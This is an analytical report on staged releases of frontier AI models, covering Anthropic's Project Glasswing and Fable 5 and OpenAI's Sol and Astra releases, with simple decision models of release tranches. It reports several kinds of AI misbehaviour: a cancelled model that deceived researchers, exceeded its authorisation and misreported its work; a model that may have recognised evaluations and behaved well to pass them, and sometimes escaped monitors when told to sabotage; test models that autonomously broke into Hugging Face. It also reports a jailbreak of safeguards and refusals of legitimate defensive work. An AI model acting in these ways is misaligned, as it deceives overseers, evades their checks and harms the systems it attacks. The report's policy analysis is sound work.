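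Anthropic shared the model with defenders through Project Glasswing. Eleven outside companies and foundations joined at the launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Over 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and promised to report within 90 days on what it had learned.

Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public. Before releasing any model of that strength, it wanted safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to try them first on a weaker Opus model. There would therefore be two trials, one giving trusted users the strong model and the other giving the public the weaker model with the new safeguards. Attackers could reveal some of their methods in the second trial while the stakes were lower. But neither trial would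 show what the public, including criminals, would do with the strong model.

### Good news that is also bad news

Anthropic reported on 22 May in *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) that, after a month, the partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity, the two highest grades, in their software. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them in those two grades, and judged the model's false-alarm rate to be better than that of human testers. One bank used the model to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

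The clearest comparison comes from Mozilla, which found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. That was over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time, so the change of model may not explain the whole increase.

The update has no comparable figures on misuse. Glasswing partners want to protect their own code, so their good behaviour is little evidence of how others would behave. Anthropic learned about the danger mostly from tests. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks from start to finish.

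The partners' successes also showed how dangerous the model could be, because an attacker using it could have found the same flaws. In the two-tranche example, good results from the first tranche made it safer to open the second. With Claude Mythos, each report that the model was finding more flaws than expected made a general release look both more useful and more dangerous.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

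Besides the partners' software, Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. The figures for 22 May show how far fixing flaws lagged behind finding them.

| Serious flaws in open-source software | Number |
|---|---|
| Estimated by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by security experts | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
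| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The 530 include some flaws that maintainers had asked to receive unchecked. If the share confirmed as serious stayed the same, the 6,202 candidates would contain nearly 3,900 serious flaws, of which maintainers had patched about 2%. A patch took two weeks on average. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

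Anthropic also said the number of patches was low because most projects were still within the 90 days that the industry usually allows before a flaw becomes public, and because some projects fix flaws without announcing it. But if maintainers made all 75 patches after 7 April, they still averaged fewer than two a day. Fixing 3,900 flaws would take about 11 a day over a year, or about 21 a day over six months.

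Companies can fix their own code much faster. Customers of Claude Security, a tool that scans software and suggests patches, fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks using the publicly available model Opus 4.7. Those flaws may have been less serious on average, but the companies didn't have to report them to volunteers and wait. A delay of a few months therefore helps a company with its own engineers more than it helps an open-source project with two unpaid maintainers. In both cases, a patch protects only the users who install it.

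Anthropic later described Glasswing as a "window of time" for defenders in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Such a window is valuable even if nobody learns anything about the model. Suppose the first tranche in the two-tranche example consists of defenders who use the time to fix flaws. Their fixes halve the loss from later opening a harmful model to the second tranche, from 3 to 1.5. The delay reduces the second tranche's value by 10%.

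| Plan | Value if defenders fix nothing | Value if they halve the later loss |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone at once | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Defenders first, the rest later whatever happens | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Defenders first, look, then decide | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Because the second plan is a commitment, time for defence raises the value of the best commitment from 0.40 to 0.65. Time for defence adds nothing to the third plan, which never releases a harmful model to the second tranche. The ratio of the adaptive plan's value to the best commitment's value therefore falls from 2.3 to about 1.4. If the first tranche provides no information about misuse, the second and third plans are worth the same.

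Anthropic could have gained this part of Glasswing's benefit, the patches, by announcing in April a fixed date for opening the model. The patches are therefore evidence that the delay was useful, but not that watching the first users was useful.

The window is also dangerous because attackers can find the same flaws and exploit them before they are patched. CyberScoop cites a joint report in which three security groups, the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP, concluded that organisations are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers who use AI to exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them.

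### The defenders outside

On 2 June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations to join Project Glasswing, provided they met its security requirements. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it chose them mainly by how much damage an attack on their code could do, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new members came from more than 15 countries and included power, water and healthcare providers. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency were among them. Anthropic declined to name the new participants, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so outsiders could not check how well its choices fitted the damage criterion.

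Anthropic had the first group's results by then, but it did not name any result that would have stopped the expansion. It said that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer yet had the safeguards for a general release.

It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cybersecurity tools. The 200 members were at most about 0.1% of that number. Others had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

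Leaving so many organisations without access to Mythos did less harm than one might expect. A hospital that uses Firefox benefits from Mozilla's patches without having access itself, and it could already scan its own code with a weaker public model. If Anthropic admits the makers of the most widely used software first, each organisation it adds later also brings less benefit. But a hospital with unusual software of its own had to wait for help with flaws that only the strongest models can find.

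How long Anthropic could wait before widening access depended on its competitors. It expected many other companies to have models as strong as Mythos Preview within six to twelve months of the June expansion, and warned that they might release them without safeguards against misuse. On that estimate, the defenders' head start would end between December 2026 and June 2027, and an organisation that got access six months late could have no head start at all.

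Early signs suggested that the forecast was not too pessimistic. By 1 July, a Chinese model had matched a top US model on key cybersecurity benchmarks, according to Tech Brew's *Anthropic's top models are back*. In August, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

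### Fable 5 reaches everyone for three days

In late May, Anthropic said that it was making swift progress and promised to release a Mythos-class model to the public "soon" (9to5Mac, 2026). It released one, Fable 5, on 9 June, a week after saying that it did not yet have the necessary safeguards. A small number of Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards.

In early June, Anthropic had said that the difficulty was making safeguards both strong and precise. Its explanations suggest that it got around this with Fable 5 by giving up much of the precision. The model's classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers, blocked many harmless requests to catch more of the harmful ones. Anthropic later wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had made this safety margin much larger than in any earlier release. Some defenders therefore got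 a model that refused part of their legitimate work.

The evidence for this step came mainly from testing. Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on the safeguards in the month before the launch. Internal teams, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private firms spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak, a way of asking that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. Two months of use by Glasswing partners could not have provided this evidence, because nobody had asked the partners to attack the safeguards.

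Anthropic did prepare to learn from the public release. It required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could study attempts to get round the safeguards, even though this hurt its relations with them.

On 12 June, the government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm and had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user from both. Its other models stayed available. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government feared hostile actors could get round Fable 5's safeguards.

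The government's concern followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that weaker models, including some from competitors, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this conclusion, but Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, also reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk that other public models lacked. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes him as saying that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the government's action.

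Amazon's finding was evidence about the safeguards. It did not show that anyone had used Fable 5 to do harm. Anthropic said it knew of no bypass that had led to a harmful result, but three days was too short to conclude much from that, because an attacker might need weeks to find a bypass.

Anthropic objected that a rule of recalling a model over one narrow bypass would stop almost all releases. The two-tranche example supports this if we add false alarms. Let q again be the chance that a harmful model triggers an alarm, and let f be the chance that a harmless one does. If the developer stops for good at any alarm, releasing in steps is worth

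0.4 + 0.6q − 0.8f.

Releasing in steps beats an immediate full launch, which is worth 0.4, only if q is more than 4/3 of f. Anthropic believes that every current model has some narrow bypass. If testers always find one, safe and dangerous models set off the alarm equally often, so q and f are both 1. Releasing in steps is then worth 0.2, the same as opening one tranche and never opening the second.

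The government's order stopped the release only temporarily, so the false alarm did less harm than in this formula. The order still left hundreds of millions of people without the model for nearly three weeks.

### How the two models came back

Mythos 5 returned first, on 26 June, when the government allowed Anthropic to restore it to more than 100 US companies and agencies. Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, stayed offline. This order makes sense if the main concern is who uses a model, since Anthropic could vet Mythos users but not the public. Glasswing's foreign partners were still waiting for Mythos 5 at the end of June. Also on 26 June, OpenAI limited its new model GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request.

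The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding, which led to more refusals.

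This is the clearest case in the Mythos release of an observation changing access. A bypass led to a withdrawal, and a better classifier helped restore access. But neither Anthropic nor the government had specified beforehand which kinds of bypass should lead to a recall. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, then began drafting a scale that rates bypasses by how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into an attack, and how easily others could find them. With agreed thresholds, the scale could turn a general promise to respond into an adaptive policy that outsiders can check.

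Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, so officials could test both before a broad release. Developers can then learn some of what they would otherwise have learned from public use. To find what testers miss, Anthropic invited outside researchers to report ways to bypass Fable 5's safeguards after the model's return.

### Sharing results without sharing the model

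In August, Anthropic began letting more defenders use Mythos 5 without giving them direct access to it. Business customers could have the model scan their code through Claude Security. They received a list of flaws and suggested patches but could not ask the model to write an exploit. Anthropic planned to build Mythos 5 into other companies' security products in the same way.

This splits a tranche by capability as well as by user. It gives defenders much of the benefit while removing the easiest route to misuse, so Anthropic can include people it trusts less. Customers are supposed to scan only code they own, but a dishonest one might still scan stolen code and use the list of flaws for an attack. Anthropic also created a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source security, which addresses the shortage of people and tools for patching more directly than giving another large company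 access would.

On 6 October, six months after the first fifty organisations got access, Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program to three levels: Defense, Red Team (for authorised attacks on a client's systems) and Specialized. Glasswing members moved to Specialized. Anthropic says independent researchers and volunteer maintainers can apply for Defense, so defenders no longer have to work for a large institution to be eligible.

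On 9 November, Anthropic released another upgrade to the general public, Fable 5.2, with safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that passed verification could apply for Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer restrictions (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

### The pause on general release

Three weeks later, on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models and pushed back some launches. The pause will last until the company's misuse classifiers improve. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the classifiers still fell short of what stronger models need. The pause does not affect models that are already public.

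Anthropic set the same condition in April, but a stronger model raises the standard the classifiers must meet. The passage gives no end date and no measure of when the classifiers will be good enough. Anthropic can therefore adapt the length of the pause to its progress, but outsiders can't tell how close the pause is to ending.

Amodei also announced a separate measure, a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining, the first stage of training, for Anthropic's next model. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), the delay gives Anthropic time to improve security and alignment, and no incident prompted it.

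In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that developers' choices affect the risk of disaster from AI, so building it is not like rolling dice with fixed odds. This gives a different reason to wait from the adaptivity gap. In the two-tranche example, waiting only reveals whether a model is harmful, but a pause spent on better classifiers can make the same model safer to release. As with time for patching, some of this benefit would come even if the release date were fixed in advance. But nobody knows how long better classifiers will take, so a developer who fixes the date may release too early or wait longer than necessary.

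Competitors again limit how much a long pause can achieve. Amodei calls six weeks a substantial delay because the leading US companies are usually within a few months of each other and seldom lead Chinese models by more than a year. If another company releases an equally strong model with weak safeguards, holding back Anthropic's model would prevent little misuse and deprive defenders of a tool. Giving verified defenders access means fewer of them go without the model, if Anthropic keeps adding them while the general release is on hold.

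A pause on general release also doesn't cover use by Anthropic's own staff, who use a model first. In August, they were already making heavy use of Model 2, which was stronger than Mythos 5 and which the company had no plans to release. Amodei has since said that Anthropic limited internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models. Outside evaluators, including the research group METR, now have "employee-like access" to Anthropic's models. Their job, unlike that of Glasswing's partners, is to look for what could go wrong.

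## GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra: approved customers and alpha testers

Anthropic took six months to get from its first fifty organisations to a programme that independent defenders could apply to join. OpenAI moved faster in the summer of 2026, when it expanded access to GPT-5.6 Sol, then its strongest model, from about 20 customers to the general public in 13 days. In September it launched the stronger GPT-6 Astra but gave the model's most advanced cybersecurity functions only to a small group of alpha testers. Later that month it cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, before launch.

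| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tranche | About 20 customers | Alpha testers, for advanced cyber functions | None |
| Evidence | Government tests, customers' experience of the safeguards | Astra's performance among the testers | Internal tests of honesty and of staying within authorisation |
| Published rule for going further | None | "The right calibration" | An unspecified "bar" |
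| Who decided | The US government and OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |

### Thirteen days with about twenty customers

The White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. The US government had never asked a developer to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that the offices made the request because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI proposed customers for the limited release and the government gave feedback on them, as Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*. OpenAI did not name the customers.

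OpenAI went along with this but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from developers, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. The same announcement also gave OpenAI's own reasons for a phased release, including uncertainty about how people might combine the model with other tools. We can't tell whether OpenAI would have staged the release if nobody had asked.

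OpenAI wanted to learn from the preview whether the safeguards held back misuse and whether legitimate users could still do their normal work. Like the partners in Project Glasswing, the twenty approved customers could answer the second question much better than the first. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that approved organisations could also get versions with relaxed safeguards. Anyone who used those versions learned even less about how well the normal safeguards worked.

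Evidence about misuse came from testing instead. OpenAI spent over 700,000 hours of processor time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, and human experts kept attacking the safeguards during the preview. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran its own evaluation. Quartz (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described a "collaborative back and forth" in which federal reviewers raised concerns and OpenAI resolved them. The government then approved a broad release, which began on 9 July. Quartz's account does not include the reviewers' concerns or any finding from the 20 customers. Based on the public record, the approval may have relied entirely on lab testing, which could have been done without giving any customer access to the model.

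Sol was OpenAI's strongest released model for 69 days, from the start of the preview until Astra launched, and the 13-day preview took up about 19% of that time. Treating that share as the loss from waiting overstates the loss, because Sol stayed useful after Astra arrived. With that estimate, δ in the two-tranche example would be 0.81, and waiting would be worthwhile if the preview had at least an 8% chance of exposing a harmful model. A government evaluation should easily meet that threshold, but 13 days of watching 20 well-behaved customers might not.

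Critics objected more to the lack of rules than to the delay. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result an "informal" licensing regime. Roytburg and Nolan report the worry that without published criteria or an appeal process, the government could favour some companies over others. The lack of criteria also makes planning harder, because a developer who doesn't know which test result would keep a model closed can't plan its response in advance.

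In June President Trump had signed an order for a voluntary framework under which agencies could examine powerful models for up to 30 days before release, but the framework did not exist yet. A time limit like that pushes toward a fixed schedule because, although reviewers can ask for changes, the release goes ahead if they find nothing by the last day.

### What "the right calibration" could mean

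Part of the rule for Astra was public. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets the precautions required at each level of risk, has a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model crosses it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at this level, and the framework then required stronger safeguards before release.

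Outsiders can therefore roughly check what triggered the extra caution, but the condition for ending it is much vaguer. OpenAI judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, a standard that outsiders can't measure. For the advanced cyber functions, it told reporters that it would watch how Astra performed among the alpha testers and widen access once it was confident in the calibration and the benefit to defenders.

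In a test published by OpenAI, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt against Astra had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker would need eight attempts for an even chance of success. Against Sol, at 41% per attempt, two would give a better than even chance. Real attempts are not independent, and Astra's refusals are only one layer of defence. Separate classifiers check the conversation, and repeated attempts can draw attention to an account.

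The figure doesn't cover the requests that Astra should have accepted. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI admitted the limits would also block some legitimate defensive work. At launch, anyone with access to Astra could use it to review code and write patches. But it refused to write a proof-of-concept exploit, a working demonstration that a flaw is real, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Defenders often want such a demonstration before they spend time on a fix.

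This kind of caution had already hindered one company's defense against an attack. In July, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to fight the attack, but they refused, so it turned to an openly available Chinese model, according to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026). The refusals prevented no misuse and led a defender to use a model whose developer could not monitor the work. Many other defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

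How strict a safeguard should be depends partly on how common malicious requests are among its users. As an invented example, suppose a safeguard blocks 91.5% of malicious requests and 5% of legitimate ones, and the public sends one malicious request for every 1,000 legitimate ones. The safeguard then blocks about 55 legitimate requests for each malicious one it stops, which is justified if stopping one malicious request matters more than letting 55 legitimate ones through. If vetted defenders send only one malicious request per 100,000 legitimate ones, as they might, the same safeguard would block about 5,500 legitimate requests for each malicious one, which is much harder to justify.

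On this reading, the right safeguards depend on who the users are, and OpenAI's access programme reflects this. Its Daybreak Blue tier gives approved defenders a general model with safeguards adjusted for security work, while Daybreak Red offers specialised models for riskier research, as Morris describes in *Daybreak Blue and Red Give Defenders New Access to Frontier AI*. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of cyber requests from accounts it considers high-risk.

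The alpha testers could supply only one of the three numbers in the example. They protect critical infrastructure, so their complaints would show how often Astra blocks legitimate work. People hired to attack Astra have to measure the share of malicious requests that it blocks. The most important number is how many malicious requests the next group of users will send, which nobody can measure before letting them in.

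### The model that OpenAI cancelled

GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October. OpenAI expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). But in internal tests, it tried to deceive researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorised scope and one of reporting what it had done. OpenAI announced on 28 September that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

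Finding a problem this early is worth more than finding it in the first tranche. In the two-tranche example, suppose an internal test catches a harmful model with probability p before anyone has access, with no false alarms, and the developer releases to everyone if the test finds nothing. The plan is worth

0.4 + 1.2p.

Without an internal test, a staged release is worth 0.4 + 0.6q, where q is the chance that the first tranche exposes the harm. An internal test adds twice as much value as equally reliable observation of real use, because it protects both tranches instead of one. A test that catches only half of all harmful models (p = 0.5) therefore gives a value of 1.0, the same as perfect observation of the first tranche. Combining the two would raise the value to 1.3.

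Internal tests are well suited to finding the faults that OpenAI found in GPT-6.1 Astra, because a model that exceeds its authorisation or misreports its work will often do so for a tester as well as for a customer. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated over 54,000 of its own coding tasks, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks with easier, forbidden targets nearby. Sol, running without its normal safeguards, went after those targets about half the time, while Astra never did.

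Such evidence is limited because the model may detect that it is being tested. The news site Transformer points out that Astra was remarkably good at recognising evaluations, so it may have behaved well in order to pass. If so, p is lower than the results suggest, and evidence from real use matters more. OpenAI prepared for this by monitoring Astra for misaligned behaviour wherever outside customers use it with tools.

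OpenAI does not cancel every release when a model does worse than its predecessor on a safety test. Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's, and when researchers told it to sabotage certain tasks, it sometimes escaped OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI reported this decline and released Astra anyway, noting that the decline came mostly from tests that told Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. That may well be a reasonable judgement, but outsiders can't tell from OpenAI's explanation of the cancellation which declines will stop a release.

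### Who could use Astra afterwards

On 3 September OpenAI gave Astra to a limited set of organisations and said that paying users would follow "over the coming days". It also promised defenders less restrictive safeguards through Daybreak "in the coming weeks". Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* that on 5 November OpenAI was extending Astra through Daybreak Blue to more organisations and to individual security researchers. Riley does not mention any calibration figure that OpenAI had reached by then.

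GPT-6 Cyber, launched the same day, is a version of Astra trained for authorised searches for software flaws. It went first to selected Daybreak Red customers, and the rest of that tier was due to get it within weeks. Without special safety instructions, it went outside its authorised targets in 0.07% of test runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6-Cyber. In an early trial on Firefox, it found 81 previously unknown flaws that Mozilla rated as high severity, and Mozilla has fixed many of them. The trial is good evidence of benefit but also, as with Project Glasswing, evidence of what an attacker with the same model could find.

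Seven weeks after cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI released its general model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on the same day in ChatGPT Work, its coding tool Codex and its developer interface, and paying users got access immediately, Rojas (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. The planned wait for ordinary users had shrunk from a couple of weeks with GPT-5.6 Sol to a few days with GPT-6 Astra and to nothing with GPT-6.2 Astra, even though the models were getting stronger.

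The shrinking first step could be a sensible response to experience. OpenAI checks each new model against jailbreaks found in earlier ones, so the users of one model serve, in part, as the first tranche for the next. But it could equally reflect commercial pressure or the absence of another request from the government.

Google released Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model at the time, more narrowly. On 30 September it withheld the model from the public "for now", according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), and gave vetted cybersecurity defenders access first. Within six months, three competing developers had picked the same kind of first users for their strongest models, so all three had the same gap in what they knew about misuse.

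### Telling a rule from a timetable

An outsider can't tell from the dates whether OpenAI was following a rule or a schedule with GPT-5.6 Sol, because they fit both, as they did for GPT-2. Altman had told employees before the preview that he hoped for a wider release a "couple of weeks later", and it came after 13 days.

One on-time release reveals little about whether a developer follows a fixed schedule or a genuine rule. Suppose an observer thinks the two are equally likely, and that the rule would delay one release in five. After one on-time release, the probability that there is a rule falls only from 50% to 44%. It takes ten on-time releases in a row to bring it below 10%.

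A delay or cancellation is far more informative, because a developer with a fixed schedule would never make one. OpenAI slowed Astra's release in August over its cyber capabilities and then cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, so it does adjust its launches in response to evidence. But in both cases the evidence came from pre-launch tests. None of the three decisions shows OpenAI changing a later step because of what the first users did, which is the kind of adaptation that would justify having a first tranche. Similarly, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a government order that followed a report by researchers, not after harm by users.

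Vague promises such as "in the coming weeks" make the problem worse, because they could describe a release that waits for evidence, one that waits for staff to vet applicants, or one with a date already set. OpenAI could have widened Daybreak Blue after one week or after six months, and either date could have counted as reaching the right calibration.

To show outsiders whether it follows a rule when widening access, a developer would have to name a measure, a threshold and a date before the first users get access. For Astra, OpenAI could have promised to open Daybreak Blue to more defenders in October if testers reported wrong refusals in fewer than, say, 2% of their tasks and outside experts had found no universal jailbreak. If the results then missed the threshold, postponing the release would be strong evidence that OpenAI was following a rule, and releasing on time would be strong evidence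 that it wasn't. If the results met the threshold and the release came on time, outsiders would still learn little.

If a developer publishes how much detected misuse would halt a release, attackers can stay below that level until access widens. Thresholds for wrong refusals carry little such risk, so keeping them secret protects nobody. The developer could give the misuse threshold to a government agency or an independent auditor in advance and publish it after deciding whether to widen access. For GPT-5.6, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have been an obvious first choice, since it had already evaluated the model before its wider release.

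## Which assumptions of the theory hold for AI releases

A published threshold would let outsiders check whether a developer adapts its release to the evidence, but not how much the developer gains by adapting. The theorems about networks and knapsacks bound that gain only under conditions that an AI release may not meet.

### Why the guarantees don't carry over

Most of the strong results for networks assume adaptive monotonicity and adaptive submodularity. The two-tranche release, where the model is harmless with probability 0.8, satisfies neither. If the first tranche shows that the model is harmless, the second tranche's expected value rises from 0.2 to 1, which adaptive submodularity rules out. If it shows that the model is harmful, that value falls to −3, so opening the second tranche would reduce the total, which adaptive monotonicity rules out.

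Without these conditions, the greedy rule is no longer guaranteed to achieve 63% of the best adaptive value. For example, if a harmful model causes a loss of 6 per tranche instead of 3, a planner who looks only one step ahead never opens the first tranche and gets a value of 0, while the best adaptive plan gets 0.4.

The measures of how far a problem is from the ideal lead to the same conclusion. Fujii and Sakaue's adaptive submodularity ratio, which is 1 in the ideal case, is at most 0.36 when the loss per tranche is 3 and at most 0.04 when the loss is 3.9. The regret ratio, which compares the gain from waiting with the gain from acting now, is 4 when the loss is 3.

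The constant limits on the adaptivity gap also no longer hold. Suppose the release has ten equal tranches, again with a loss of 3 each if the model is harmful. Opening all ten at once is worth 2 on average. Opening one, looking, and opening the other nine only if the model is harmless is worth 0.2 + 9 × 0.8 = 7.4, or 3.7 times as much. In the risky knapsack, a single look could improve on the best fixed plan by at most 69%. That limit assumes that item sizes are independent, but here all tranches share one model, so one look reveals whether every later tranche would be harmful.

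### What observation is still worth

Observing before an irrevocable step keeps its value without any of these conditions. Let v(s) be the expected value of the next step once the developer has seen a signal s. If the developer can still decline that step, seeing the signal first is worth

E[ max(0, v(s)) ] − max(0, E[ v(s) ]).

In the two-tranche example, v(s) is 1 with probability 0.8 and −3 with probability 0.2. The first term is 0.8 and the second is 0.2, so the signal is worth 0.6. The difference can't be negative, however the tranches are related, because the developer can ignore the signal. It is zero when no signal that could arrive in time would change the decision.

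The expression leaves out losses from delay and any harm to the first users. A developer has to estimate both, along with the value of the expression, for its own model because no theorem gives general figures.

### Redirecting places and learning about the model

Observing early results can help a planner redirect a limited budget, or it can reveal a fact that applies to every later step. In the nine-person network it does only the first, because Ana's result shows only where the second starter will help most. A planner with three starters would pick Ana, Ben and Carla, reach all nine people every time and gain nothing by watching.

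In the two-tranche release, the developer can open as many tranches as it likes. Opening them one at a time is better only because both tranches get the same model. If the tranches' risks were independent, the first result would not help predict the second, and opening them one at a time would be worth 0.4, the same as opening both at once.

Real releases offer both gains, but each needs different evidence. Anthropic had limited usage credits and expert time for Project Glasswing, so the first partners' results could help it decide where further places would lead to the most useful fixes. If those results were independent and extra places never did harm, the 58% limit on the gain from watching would apply to this choice. The results are only roughly independent, because a model that does well on one company's browser will probably do well on another's.

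Usage data from vetted defenders is good evidence for deciding who gets access next, since the next places will go to similar organisations, but it is much weaker evidence of the damage a general release could do.

### The releases side by side

The table compares four releases on the conditions that determine how much a developer can learn from one release step before the next. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI offered its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own services for 12 days before anyone could download it.

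| Condition | GPT-2 | Claude Mythos | GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence from one step applies to the next | Partly: each size was stronger | Partly: models and safeguards changed | Mostly: same model, different safeguards | Partly: later users can retrain it |
| First users resemble later ones | Yes | No | No | Mostly, but attackers could wait |
| Developer can see how people use it | Only in public forums | Yes | Yes | Only on its own services |
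| Developer can withdraw access | No | Yes | Yes | Only until it published the weights |
| First places are limited | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stated condition for the next step | No threshold | Better safeguards, no measure | "The right calibration" | A date |

No release meets all the conditions. The public launch of Fable 5 came closest, because ordinary users had the model and Anthropic could both study attacks and withdraw access. But Anthropic released it to everyone at once rather than in tranches.

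### Evidence that arrives after the decision

OpenAI took a week to learn that models it was testing had attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, according to Forlini. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, discovered the attack on its own. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an AI agent system carried out the whole intrusion autonomously and gained access to some internal datasets and several credentials.

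OpenAI was better placed to notice this attack than one by a customer, because the models were running in its own tests. Fortune (2026) reported that one of the models was an internal prototype. The attack also shows that a developer can cause harm before it opens the first tranche, although "release to nobody" has a value of exactly 0 in the two-tranche example. OpenAI has since added more monitoring of its agents, so it might notice a similar attack sooner.

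A delay like this uses up much of a short trial. If misuse took a week to discover, only misuse from the first six days of GPT-5.6 Sol's 13-day preview could have affected the decision to widen access. Suppose incidents happen at a constant rate, and a 13-day trial with no delay has a 50% chance of exposing a harmful model. A week's delay in discovering misuse reduces that chance to 27%. In the two-tranche example, waiting is then worthwhile only if the second tranche keeps at least 55% of its value, compared with 40% without the delay.

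A developer can partly correct for late reports. If it knows of two incidents after 13 days and each takes a week to surface, those two happened in the first six days, so the true number so far is probably about 2 × 13/6, or four. The correction should be larger if use is growing, because the most recent days then contain more than their share of incidents. This correction does not help when no incidents have been reported, which is likely in a short trial with few users.

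### Misuse that nobody counts

Some misuse is never detected. Suppose a developer has closed 100 abusive accounts. If its monitoring catches half of all abusive accounts, another 100 remain, but if it catches only 5%, 1,900 remain. A fall from 100 closures a month to 50 could mean that there is less abuse or that abusers have become better at hiding it.

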